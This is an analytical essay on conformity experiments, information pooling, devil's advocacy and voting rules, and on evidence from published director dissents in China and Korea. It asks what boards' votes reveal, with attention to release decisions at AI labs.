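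Support from an ally can also disappear. Asch had a partner answer correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 subjects resisted the majority completely. The partner then joined the majority, and the subjects conformed about as often as if they had never had an ally. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. A director who objects in discussion and then votes yes for the sake of unity acts roughly like the partner who joined the majority, leaving any colleague who shares the objection to face the vote alone.

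Asch's interviews with his subjects afterwards are the study's best evidence on whether people were hiding their views or changing them. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others gave the same answers aloud but suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker. Some of the independent subjects had come to believe the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done it, so asking directors later whether they had felt pressure may not help much.

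The basic result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern and placed each with five coached students. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% among those who received one Swiss franc for each correct answer. An earlier meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, which Franzen and Mader cite, covered 44 close replications and found an average error rate of 25%.

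Franzen and Mader then asked the same people yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. When the coached students said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said so too, compared with 29% when the coached students said the opposite. The average gap over five such questions was 38 percentage points. Answering these questions is closer to a board's work than judging lines, because the answer isn't visible on a card. Still, the questions were general, and the subjects may never have thought much about them.

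Some of this influence probably reflects real changes of mind. Franzen and Mader describe an older experiment by Crutchfield in which subjects answered anonymously. Asked whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, 58% of those who saw a group agree also agreed, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. Embarrassment can hardly explain so large a gap if the answers were anonymous. A secret ballot might therefore let directors express views they are hiding, but it would do little about those who have already changed their minds.

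Changing one's view to match a group can be sensible. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants, also described by Franzen and Mader, paying for correct answers reduced conformity on an easy task and increased it on a hard one. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since people have good reason to copy others when they badly want to be right and can't tell what the answer is. Judging whether a new AI model is dangerous is much more like the hard task, so board members have a similar reason to copy their colleagues, even though those colleagues may be copying each other.

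### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can also go wrong when everyone is honest and nobody feels pressure. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four psychology students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all of this information. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. The four members together still had all the information, and Stasser and Titus warned them that what they had each read might differ.

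When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose A. When the information was split among members, only 18% did. Discussion didn't correct the problem. In the version designed to make B look best to everyone, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability, since a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each member mentions each fact she knows with probability 0.3. A fact known to all four members comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. On a board of seven, a fact known to everyone comes up 92% of the time. Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, so the facts against it are the least likely to come up.

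Researchers call this kind of task a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups often fail to share what only one member knows. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) cites that analysis and a 2007 review that put the usual success rate between zero and 30%. Nearly all of the earlier work used students, but Coffeng and colleagues gave the task to 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who had to choose a manager in groups of three. In a pre-test, all eight board members who saw the complete profiles picked the same candidate.

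When the information was split, 42 of the 47 groups reached a unanimous decision, but only eight of those chose the best candidate. The other 34 were also fairly confident, and a group's confidence was not significantly related to whether it chose well. Groups that finished sooner were more confident. When at least two of the three members started with the same preference, the group chose that candidate 83% of the time, so discussion seldom changed the outcome.

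The board members' performance is partly excusable because nobody told them that their information differed, they worked from memory, and the whole exercise took half an hour. Real directors have the papers in front of them. But directors at OpenAI and Anthropic probably read much the same staff reports as their fellow board members, so the facts that only some of them know are likely to be ones those reports leave out, such as something an engineer told one director in private.

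Stasser and Titus had hoped that groups would pool more information if their members disagreed at the start, but they found no sign of it. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested the idea more carefully in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), with 135 groups of three German students. Each group had to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The students first read their information and privately recorded their preferences, which the experimenters used to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

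| Experiment | What members knew and preferred at the start | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus | Everyone had all the information | 83% of 18 |
| Stasser and Titus | Split information | 18% of 38 |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Everyone had all the information | 100% of 19 |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Split information, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% of 28 |
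| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Split information, members disagreed and all were wrong | 26% of 46 |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Split information, members disagreed and one was right | 62% of 42 |
| Coffeng and colleagues (board members) | Split information | 19% of 42 |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, the members shared their preferences, found that they matched, and chose the candidate without mentioning any facts about him.

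The benefit of a wrong dissenter only just reached statistical significance. The much larger benefit of a dissenter who was right also calls for some caution, because the experimenters couldn't assign those people to groups entirely at random. The comparison is still very relevant to interpreting board votes. The rules required a unanimous decision, so a group that had argued for half an hour recorded the same vote as one that had agreed from the first minute, even though the group that had argued was several times more likely to be right.

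### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A chair who wants disagreement could simply tell one director to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this would work, and ran two experiments that she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum, and the experimenters wrote every message they received. Two of each participant's supposed colleagues always agreed with the participant, while the third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When the third disagreed, the arguments were always word for word the same, but some participants believed they were sincere and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

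The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for what they already believed.

In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. A sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. A devil's advocate assigned by the experimenter did not have this effect, whether the group didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with the position she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a person playing a part because they have no prospect of changing that person's mind.

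These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and more ideas don't guarantee a better decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which devil's advocacy and similar techniques did improve group decisions. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options, and the researchers tested whether they stuck with a losing one. That tendency weakened in groups whose members had disagreed from the start and who also used a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may therefore be useful where somebody already has doubts.

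Assigned roles did not help the Dutch board members in this way. Coffeng and colleagues had each member of some groups draw a card and argue for the candidate on it, and gave other groups a checklist of pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups that used one of these procedures chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. Yet members who had followed a procedure felt that they had weighed the arguments better. An AI lab's announcement that its board had appointed a critic to argue against a release would be weaker evidence of real scrutiny than a director's unprompted objection.

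### Voting rules and watchdogs

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, used groups of three and six to test Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that juries convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed a unanimous vote, and some could deliberate before voting. Under the unanimity rule, a large share of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information suggested innocence, even though nobody pressured them to. This pattern roughly matched the theory.

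Contrary to the prediction, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that their juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. They could explain both the votes and the verdicts with a model in which jurors make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so errors protect innocent defendants and some guilty ones.

The outcome also depends heavily on how often people vote strategically. Suppose a jury has six members whose private evidence is right 70% of the time, and who want to convict if guilt is more likely than not. In theory, 65% of jurors with evidence of innocence would still vote guilty, and the jury would convict about 19% of innocent defendants. If only 50% of them did so, it would convict about 8%. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, also found that people vote strategically less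 than the theory predicts.

So a unanimity rule may be safer than the theory suggests, but yes votes under it are still poor evidence of what each voter privately saw.

One experiment, reported in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2003), did model a company's board. It combined insiders, who knew the facts but had interests of their own, with "watchdogs", who were trustworthy but uninformed. The model implied that a board with a watchdog majority could adopt the policies best for the institution, and the laboratory results strongly supported this. The model also implied that this required penalties for insiders when board members disagreed. In the laboratory such penalties had little effect, and Gillette and colleagues reported with some surprise in the 2000 version of the paper that boards adopted the good policies even without them.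 In a later comparison of board structures, they found that single boards controlled by outsiders did best.

This is mildly encouraging for Anthropic, whose trust-appointed directors know less about the models than the executives do, because it suggests that outside directors can be useful without being experts. But the experiment made the watchdogs trustworthy, and a real trust has to find such people. The experiment also gave the insiders the relevant facts. If the executives don't know that a model is dangerous, no voting arrangement will reveal it.

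### What a published vote could expose

If an AI lab published how each director voted on a release, a director who had doubts but voted yes would look the same as one who had none. Publication would reveal her doubts only if it changed her vote, and the formal models disagree about which way it would push her. A secret ballot with a published total is more likely to reveal them, because she could vote no without anyone knowing it was her. This protects her less on a small board, where colleagues can often guess who voted no.

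A director who has changed her mind casts an honest vote, but outsiders can't tell from it that she once thought otherwise. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could see such changes because they collected each person's preference privately before the discussion. A board could do the same and compare the early ballot with the final one. The comparison would show that opinions had changed, but not whether the cause was a good argument or the discomfort of being alone. Both could have played a part in an experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi, described by Franzen and Mader, in which 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue after a group discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their opinion.

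A secret ballot would not have helped the 34 Dutch groups that were unanimous and wrong, because every member could have voted sincerely and the result would have been the same. Finding a fact that nobody mentioned requires comparing what each member knew with what the group discussed, using papers, minutes or an outside reviewer who talks to members separately.

### From students to directors

Most of these subjects were students, and the results may not apply to directors, who are older, more experienced and more used to arguing. Coffeng and colleagues have largely answered this objection for the failure to pool facts, since their board members did about as badly as undergraduates. Nobody has offered a comparable answer for Asch's results, and directors may well find it easier than a nineteen-year-old does to contradict a group.

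The stakes were also tiny. One franc per answer reduced conformity by a quarter, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger sum would reduce it further or eliminate it. A release decision at an AI lab can involve billions of dollars and possibly many lives. Stakes that high might make a director braver, but they might also make her defer to whoever seems to understand the model best, as Baron's subjects deferred on the hard task.

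Most of the groups were strangers, whereas directors know each other. Familiarity could help directors share facts. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups containing people who knew each other did better than strangers when the critical clues were split among the members, but strangers did better when everyone had the same clues. Familiarity may also increase conformity. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 Bosnian replication of Asch in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to outsiders.

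Unlike Asch's subjects, directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty towards the company. The duty gives a worried director a reason to speak and a respectable excuse for doing so. But a director who opposes the chief executive has to face the same people next month and may need their support to be reappointed, whereas Asch's subjects could leave after 18 rounds and lose nothing by having disagreed.

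## Published director dissents in China and what followed them

Researchers can seldom check laboratory findings against the votes of real directors, because companies almost everywhere keep those votes secret. China is an exception. Since 2004, its listed companies have had to publish how their directors vote, and when an independent director declines to support a proposal, the company must name the director and publish her reasons. Korea publishes votes too, but the Chinese studies are especially useful here because they follow both the company and the director after the director dissents publicly.

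### What the rule puts on the record

In the late 1990s, financial scandals broke out at Chinese companies that already had independent directors. Critics began calling these directors flower vases, meaning they were only decorative, according to Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which oversees the stock market, responded in 2001 by telling listed companies to give independent directors at least a third of their board seats. The voting rule followed in 2004, as part of a code on annual reports. According to Jiang and colleagues, it was meant to make companies more transparent and give the market timely warning of trouble.

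Most published tallies are routine. Liaohe Oilfield's *第三届董事会第四次会议决议公告* (2005), a notice of board resolutions, records that the directors approved the annual report, the accounts and the profit distribution plan, each by fifteen votes to none with no abstentions. Jilin Chemical's *董事会会议决议公告* (2005), a similar notice from the following month, reports a vote of eleven to none at a meeting that only four directors attended. Four absent directors had given their votes to the chairman and three absent independent directors had given theirs to a colleague, so two people cast nine of the eleven votes. The absent directors may have read the papers and given firm instructions, or they may just have signed a form.

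Jiang and colleagues count both votes against and abstentions as dissent. In China, both count against the proposal, as they do under Delaware's default rule, and the company must disclose them in the same way. When regulators later punish a company, they also seem equally lenient toward directors who abstained and directors who voted no.

### How often directors dissent

Jiang and colleagues searched the annual reports of companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2004 to 2012. They found 859 proposals, at 609 board meetings, on which at least one independent director dissented. They estimate that about 0.6% of all board meetings had such a dissent, taking the total number of meetings from a survey of 204 companies. In an average year, about 3% of companies had a dissent. Around 70% of the contested proposals had a single dissenter, and most directors who dissented did so only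 once.

At a rate of 3% a year, about three-quarters of companies would go ten years without a dissent, or more if dissents cluster in the same companies. A decade of unanimous votes was therefore normal for a Chinese company, whether or not it was well run. If directors at AI labs are similarly reluctant to dissent, a few years without a known dissent are very weak evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic is run.

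Boards still passed 92% of the contested proposals. This is unsurprising because the median board had nine members, three of them independent, so the independent directors could all vote no and still lose six to three. Jiang and colleagues call dissent a form of passive monitoring, because its main effect is to inform people outside the board.

The dissents were mostly about money and who controlled it. Investments, mergers and restructuring accounted for 30% of them, deals with related parties such as the controlling shareholder for 16%, accounting and disclosure for 14%, and the choice of directors and executives for another 14%. Jiang and colleagues found far more routine business among the uncontested proposals from the same meetings.

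These figures probably understate how often directors disagreed. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, a summary of their research on China, Khanna and Ma suspect that the disclosure rule itself reduces dissent, because a board that must publish a no vote will work harder to settle the matter beforehand. If they are right, the published dissents are the disputes that directors failed to resolve in private. Other disputes may have ended with a better proposal or with a director giving way.

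### What happened to the companies

Jiang and colleagues counted articles in 62 business dailies that mentioned both the company and the subject of the dispute. On the day of a dissent, coverage rose to more than eight times its usual level, but in only about a quarter of cases did an article explicitly mention the disputed proposal.

In 120 cases with no other important news at the time, share prices fell by between 2.0% and 2.6%, relative to the market, over the 21 days centred on the announcement of a director's dissent. At companies with few institutional investors, the fall was between 3.0% and 3.5%, perhaps because small investors had fewer other ways to learn of trouble.

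Banks also became more cautious. New bank loans normally equalled about 27% of a company's total assets. Compared with similar companies, that share fell by 4.9 percentage points in the year after a dissent and by 7.0 points over three years. The one-year result is only weakly significant, but the three-year result is strong.

Sanctions by the CSRC and the stock exchanges, which range from public criticism to fines, provide the most striking result. Jiang and colleagues took 249 companies that had just had their first dissent and matched each with a company of similar size, in the same industry and year, that had none. They then calculated

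(change in sanctions at companies with a dissent) − (change in sanctions at matched companies)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups and of any crackdown that affected both. The estimated increase in the chance of a sanction within a year was 10.9 percentage points over a base of 7.0%, which would make the chance about 18%.

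The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The 7.0% rate in the one-year comparison represents only about 56 cases in which a company was sanctioned in a given year. In the model, dissent multiplied the odds of a sanction by an estimated 8.2, with a margin of error from about 2 to 33. If the chance of a sanction after a dissent was 18%, more than four in five companies with a dissent received no sanction in the next year.

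### Did dissent predict the trouble?

An outsider who saw a dissent had good reason to expect a sanction, so in one sense dissent predicts wrongdoing. There are at least three possible reasons for this, and they have different implications for anyone who wants to use dissent as a safety signal.

Dissent could be an early warning. A director sees a real problem, and her vote tells outsiders about it before they would otherwise have found out. The companies with dissents did have lower profits, and more of them had lent money to related parties or guaranteed those parties' loans, which are common ways for a controlling shareholder to take money out of a company.

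Dissent could also lead the CSRC to detect violations. Jiang and colleagues report that a dissent almost always triggered a CSRC investigation. In June 2004, three independent directors at Ha Ci voted against deals with its controlling shareholders. The CSRC immediately began investigating, named the dissent as the reason, and penalized the company and its chairman. Their evidence for "almost always" is this case and a newspaper article by a senior CSRC official, so the exact rate is uncertain. But if the CSRC mostly investigated companies where directors had dissented, it would have found more violations at those companies even if others had just as many.

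If a vote set off an investigation, one would expect a burst of sanctions followed by almost nothing, and the timing fits this fairly well. The increase was 10.9 points in the first year and averaged only 4.0 points a year over three years, or about 12 in total. Nearly all of it therefore seems to have come in the first year, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates cover slightly different sets of companies.

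The remaining possibility is that directors dissented because they already expected trouble with the regulator. China's Company Law gave them a good reason to, since a director may escape liability for an unlawful resolution if the minutes record her objection. Du and colleagues describe the case of Xinjiang Tunhe, where the CSRC punished directors and top executives over a false annual report but spared Du Houwen, an independent director who had said no at board meetings two months before he resigned. Regulators personally penalized 43.9% of independent directors at sanctioned companies, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting cut this risk to about 31%. A director who heard that inspectors were coming could therefore protect herself by voting no, and her vote would appear to predict an investigation that was already on its way.

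The matched comparison can't rule this out. It controls for differences between companies that stay the same over time, but not for problems that arose at one company shortly before the vote. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think that dissent both drew regulators' attention and predicted their actions.

Fei (2022) tried to separate wrongdoing from detection. The difficulty is that outsiders see a violation only if a company commits one and somebody catches it:

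P(known violation) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation)

Suppose 20% of companies break the rules and regulators catch 30% of those, so 6% of companies are known violators. If that rate doubles to 12%, either twice as many companies are breaking the rules or regulators have become twice as good at catching them. To separate these explanations, Fei used a bivariate probit with partial observability, which estimates one equation for committing a violation and another for detecting it, although the data include only violations that were detected. In this model, dissent was associated with a higher chance of detection. Fei concludes that dissent triggers investigations that uncover violations.

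This supports the idea that dissent helps regulators catch wrongdoing. It is weaker evidence than direct observation would be, because such a model can separate violations from detection only by assuming which factors affect each. The model also doesn't obviously account for anticipation. If directors dissent when they hear that inspectors are coming, dissent will be correlated with detection whether or not it contributes to it.

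*Penalties for Information Disclosure Violations and Independent Directors' Dissenting Behaviors* (2025) points in the opposite direction from the sanctions result. It examines companies that share a director with a company that regulators have penalized. Directors at these connected companies dissented more after the penalty, and their dissent was followed by better disclosure and a lower risk of penalties. Both results can be right, since a dissent may expose old violations in the short run and discourage new ones later, or directors who have just seen a penalty elsewhere may object early enough for the company to correct itself. A dissent can therefore come before more sanctions or fewer, depending on how far the problem has gone.

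### The companies where nobody objected

Judging dissent as a warning sign also requires knowing how many companies received sanctions although none of their independent directors had dissented. Jiang and colleagues don't report that number, but their figures allow a rough guess. Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies have a dissent in a given year. If 18% of those 30 and 7% of the other 970 receive a sanction the following year, about five of the sanctioned companies will have had a dissent and about 68 will not.

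| | Sanction within a year | No sanction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| No dissent | 68 | 902 | 970 |
| Total | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, more than nine in ten of the sanctioned companies had unanimous independent directors. The 7% rate comes from the matched sample and may be wrong for the whole market. But even if only 2% of companies without a dissent were sanctioned, they would still account for nearly four-fifths of the sanctions.

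Learning that a company had no dissent lowers its estimated risk of a sanction only from 7.3% to 7.0%, so a unanimous record is about as uninformative here as it was for the quiet board in the earlier worked example.

An outsider would also have to know whether directors were becoming more or less willing to object. Du and colleagues studied the formal opinions, separate from votes, that independent directors must publish on important decisions. In their sample, critical opinions fell from 67 in 2006 to 13 in 2007 and two in 2008, while the total number of opinions hardly changed. It seems unlikely that Chinese companies improved that much in two years. Khanna and Ma observe that boards and independent directors gradually learned to act strategically, which may partly explain the decline.

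### Which directors say no

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, because companies with dissents differ from other companies in many ways and comparing directors across companies can mislead. They used the 721 proposals on which at least one independent director dissented and at least one voted in favour. The company, proposal and timing were the same for every director in a comparison, so differences in their votes must come from the directors themselves. The method can't explain why some boards have no dissents, because it excludes those boards.

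In these split votes, about 34% of the independent directors dissented. Directors in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second, who had no reappointment to lose because nobody could serve a third term. A director ten years older than a colleague was about three points less likely to dissent, and this effect came almost entirely from directors who were already well known. Compared with a group that included consultants, engineers and retirees, lawyers and accountants had roughly twice the odds of dissenting, and people who ran other companies had about a third of the odds. Sharing a hometown, university, military unit or employer with the company's leaders cut the odds by about 30%.

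Directors also seem to time their dissent. Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the chairman who had appointed them was gone, or in the last 60 days before a chairman's departure. A director who owes her seat to the chairman may feel free to object only when the relationship is ending. Another possible explanation is that chairmen tend to leave when a company is in trouble, which is also when directors have more to object to. But Ma and Khanna's account fits well with the finding about second terms, and both suggest that directors can hold doubts for some time before they vote on them.

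Formally independent directors aren't necessarily more willing to dissent. In *谁是更积极的监督者* ("Who is the more active monitor?"), Zhu, Ye and Lu found that directors representing non-controlling shareholders were more likely to withhold a yes vote than insiders and the controlling shareholder's own directors, while independent directors were less likely to. Independent directors were especially cautious at state-owned companies, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a strong wish to avoid risk. A director who represents a particular group may find it easier to object than one who has only a duty to be impartial.

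Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, found that directors who were better connected to other boards dissented more, though the effect was weaker for independent directors. The researchers suggest that better-connected directors had more information and more to gain from a good public reputation.

Outside support may make directors bolder. *Governance by One-Lot Shares*, by Yuan and Zou, examines an experiment in which a quasi-official investor bought a tiny stake in some Chinese companies so that it could use a shareholder's rights there. Independent directors at these companies cast more dissenting votes than those at other companies, and less money was diverted to insiders. This is some of the best evidence that directors' silence had depended on circumstances, since a small, inquisitive shareholder was enough to change how they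 voted.

A board can also have a unanimous record because its directors are willing to dissent. Jiang and colleagues found that first-term directors dissented less than second-term directors on the same proposal, but this pattern disappeared, and if anything slightly reversed, when they compared directors across companies. They suggest that managers are less likely to put forward a dubious proposal when they know the directors are ready to oppose it. This lends some support to the innocent explanation of a long unanimous record, that managers bring the board only sound proposals.

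### What dissent costs a director

Dissenters were more likely to lose their seats. In Jiang and colleagues' data, companies reappointed 44.6% of them, compared with 55.6% of independent directors who had not dissented. Among directors on boards with a dissent, 10.7% of dissenters left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of their colleagues. Dissenters who sat on several boards left their other boards no faster than their colleagues there did, so the early departures probably had to do with the company they had opposed rather than with being tired of directorships in general. The extra risk of early departure was significant only for younger and less well-known directors.

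Researchers disagree about whether other companies reward dissenters. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more new board seats over three years than other directors on the same board. Du and colleagues found no reward and some sign of a penalty. The average number of board seats held by the critical directors they studied fell from 1.59 to 1.02 within two years.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
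|---|---|---|
| What counts as dissent | A vote against, or an abstention | A published opinion that is anything other than clean |
| Years of the dissents | 2004 to 2009 for career outcomes | 2005 to 2010 |
| Who the dissenters were compared with | Independent directors on the same board | Independent directors who issued clean opinions, at any company |
| Follow-up period | Three years | Two years |
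| New seats elsewhere | 0.15 more | 0.04 fewer |
| Seat at the company concerned | 10.7% left early, against 7.1% | 46% kept it, against 58% |

The fall from 1.59 to 1.02 overstates the penalty. Independent directors must leave after six years, so some would have lost seats anyway, and those who issued only clean opinions lost seats too. After Du and colleagues adjusted for age, experience and similar factors, critical directors did worse by only about an eighth of a seat on their measure of average change.

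The choice of comparison group could explain much of the disagreement. Critical directors mostly served at troubled companies, where return on assets averaged −2.4%, compared with 3.2% elsewhere. Du and colleagues didn't adjust for the company's condition when they measured changes in board seats. If other companies avoid anyone who sat on a failing board, its silent directors will suffer too, and comparing critical directors with directors of healthy companies will make the harm look like a result of dissent. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing directors from the same board, so their result is more relevant to a director deciding whether to speak against a bad proposal.

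But that director should expect little net gain. Jiang and colleagues' 0.15-seat gain doesn't subtract the seat she may lose. Her chance of reappointment is 11 percentage points lower, which amounts to about 0.11 of a seat if she is in her first term, and she may also have to leave early. The gain also went mainly to directors who had been little known, and they were the most at risk of losing their current seat.

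Investors were more appreciative of critical directors than employers were. Du and colleagues found that a company's shares fell by about 1% in the three days around a critical opinion. They estimate that shares in other companies where the critic was a director rose by up to 1.5% after adjustment, though the unadjusted rise was only 0.3% and could easily be chance. They think that shareholders value a vigilant director but that controlling shareholders, who choose the directors, often prefer a lax one.

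Staying silent also puts directors at risk if the company's misconduct is later discovered. Jiang and colleagues traced the careers of 90 independent directors at sanctioned companies, 61 of whom regulators had punished personally. Punishment raised the chance of a demotion in a director's main job from almost nothing to nearly 10%. But directors could sometimes gain some protection without dissenting. Regulators tended to treat a board's independent directors alike as long as one of them had objected, so a cautious director could let a colleague take the risk of dissenting.

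### When penalties rose

A revised Securities Law that took effect in China in March 2020 raised the penalties for directors who miss a fraud. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exodus*, calculate that the penalties for directors of companies that misreport became 17 times as large. They argue that a seat is therefore worth keeping only if the risk of being caught is below one-seventeenth of the old limit. Suppose a director earns 50,000 yuan and would have to pay 300,000 if regulators caught the company misreporting. The seat is worth keeping if the chance of that is below one in six. With a penalty 17 times as large, the chance has to be below about one in a hundred.

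Many directors resigned, especially from companies where misreporting was more likely, and they had often dissented first. Beneish and colleagues found that most of these dissents arose because directors couldn't establish whether the company's financial reports were reliable. Such a director may vote no because she lacks the information to vote yes, not necessarily because she has discovered fraud. A director of an AI lab could easily be in the same position when reading a safety assessment.

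In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, a later account of this research, Yang treats dissent and resignation as complementary signals of misreporting. Dissents over financial reporting often preceded resignations, and share prices fell when directors resigned. But heavier penalties also led to departing directors being replaced by people whose characteristics suggested they were worse at monitoring. Three times as many companies bought liability insurance for their directors, and two years after the law passed, a new regulation exempted independent directors from penalties in various circumstances.

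If the most conscientious directors object and then leave, and less demanding people replace them, the board's later votes will be more unanimous and less informative. An outsider who saw only the vote totals might think the dispute had been settled.

The Chinese system has changed a good deal since 2012, when Jiang and colleagues' data end, so their figures may no longer hold. Qiu (2023), in *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms*, describes rules that the CSRC approved in July 2023 as the first significant reform of the system since 2001, prompted partly by a financial scandal and the resignations that followed. In its explanatory note on those rules, *关于《上市公司独立董事管理办法》的立法说明*, the CSRC admits that independent directors had an unclear role, too few means of supervision and responsibilities out of proportion to their powers. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), listed companies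 also had until 2026 to replace their separate supervisory boards with audit committees made up mainly of independent directors.

It is too early to say whether directors now object more often. The China Association for Public Companies reports in *独董制度执行简报* (2026), a bulletin marking three years of reform, that independent directors have become more active and more independent. The bulletin reprints extracts from 27 of their annual reports as model cases, but hand-picked examples can't show how common such behaviour is. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) is less optimistic. It reviews three major scandals and the reforms they illustrate, and concludes that concentrated ownership is still the main cause of corporate misconduct.

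### How much carries over to AI labs

A published dissent mattered in China largely because the CSRC investigated, and banks and investors knew that it would. Share prices may have fallen partly in response to the expected investigation, and not only to what the director had revealed. American regulators have no comparable practice of opening a case because a director voted no. If OpenAI or Anthropic published a dissent, its effect would depend on whether journalists, investors or a state attorney general pursued it.

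Share prices would also be a less reliable guide to the meaning of dissent at an AI lab. In China, an independent director who opposes a deal with the controlling shareholder is usually trying to protect the other shareholders' money, so those shareholders have reason to sell when she loses the vote. A director who opposes the release of an AI model may be trying to protect the public from a product that would make shareholders richer, so investors could respond to her defeat by buying.

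The subject matter differs too. A Chinese director with accounting training could often see from the papers that a loan guarantee was suspicious, while a director of an AI lab has to judge whether tests would have revealed a dangerous ability. A regulator who investigated her dissent might be no better able to tell whether she was right. Without a later finding that settles the matter, her dissent is harder to evaluate as a warning, and other companies would find it harder to tell whether she was perceptive or merely difficult.

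The findings about incentives probably apply better to AI labs, because they depend less on Chinese law. Directors objected more when they had no reappointment to lose, when the person who appointed them had left, and when they represented someone other than the controlling shareholder. The directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't owe their seats to the chief executive, but they still depend on the trust for reappointment. Their silence about a release would therefore be least informative when the trustees favoured it.

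## Near-unanimous boards in Korean vote records and Israeli minutes

Korea has published directors' votes for about as long as China has, yet its directors almost never vote no, so publishing votes is not enough to produce dissent. The Korean records can't show how much directors disagree before they vote. In Israel, however, two researchers obtained the full minutes of eleven companies and found that directors who had argued against a proposal often voted for it anyway.

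### What Korean companies have to publish

Before each annual shareholders' meeting, a listed Korean company must report what its outside directors did during the year. (A recent law renamed them independent directors.) *Board Diversity and Director Dissent in Corporate Boards* (Kim and Oh, 2017, preliminary draft) describes the standard form, which lists the date of every board meeting, each proposal, each outside director's vote or absence, and the result. It dates the requirement to March 2001, when Korea wanted more transparent companies after the Asian financial crisis. *Outside Director Tenure Limit* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) puts the start at 2003.

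The rule doesn't cover inside directors, whom Kim and Oh assume always vote yes. It also allows long delays. Most companies hold their annual meeting in March, so a no vote cast in April can stay unpublished for eleven months. If AI labs followed the same timetable, the public might learn that a director had opposed a model's release only after a newer model had replaced it.

### A year of votes

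In June 2026 The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, reviewed the disclosures of 100 affiliates of the country's largest conglomerates. Their boards had considered 2,929 items. They passed 99.73% of them and rejected or deferred the other eight. Directors cast 22 votes against and abstained 14 times.

Only 15 items, about one in 200, drew an objection, and seven of those passed anyway. When LG Electronics decided in January 2025 to take control of Bear Robotics, a robot maker, one outside director thought the two businesses were a poor fit and asked for a more cautious review. The other six directors approved the deal. POSCO International joined a gas project in Alaska despite one vote against it.

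Most of the eight items that failed were not victories for the outside directors. At the drug maker Hugel, every inside and outside director opposed a grant of stock options. SK's outside directors unanimously rejected two items that the controlling shareholder's own directors also opposed. If management no longer supports a proposal, the board can vote it down without a confrontation, and each of those votes still counts as opposition. The 36 votes against and abstentions therefore probably overstate how often outside directors stood up to management.

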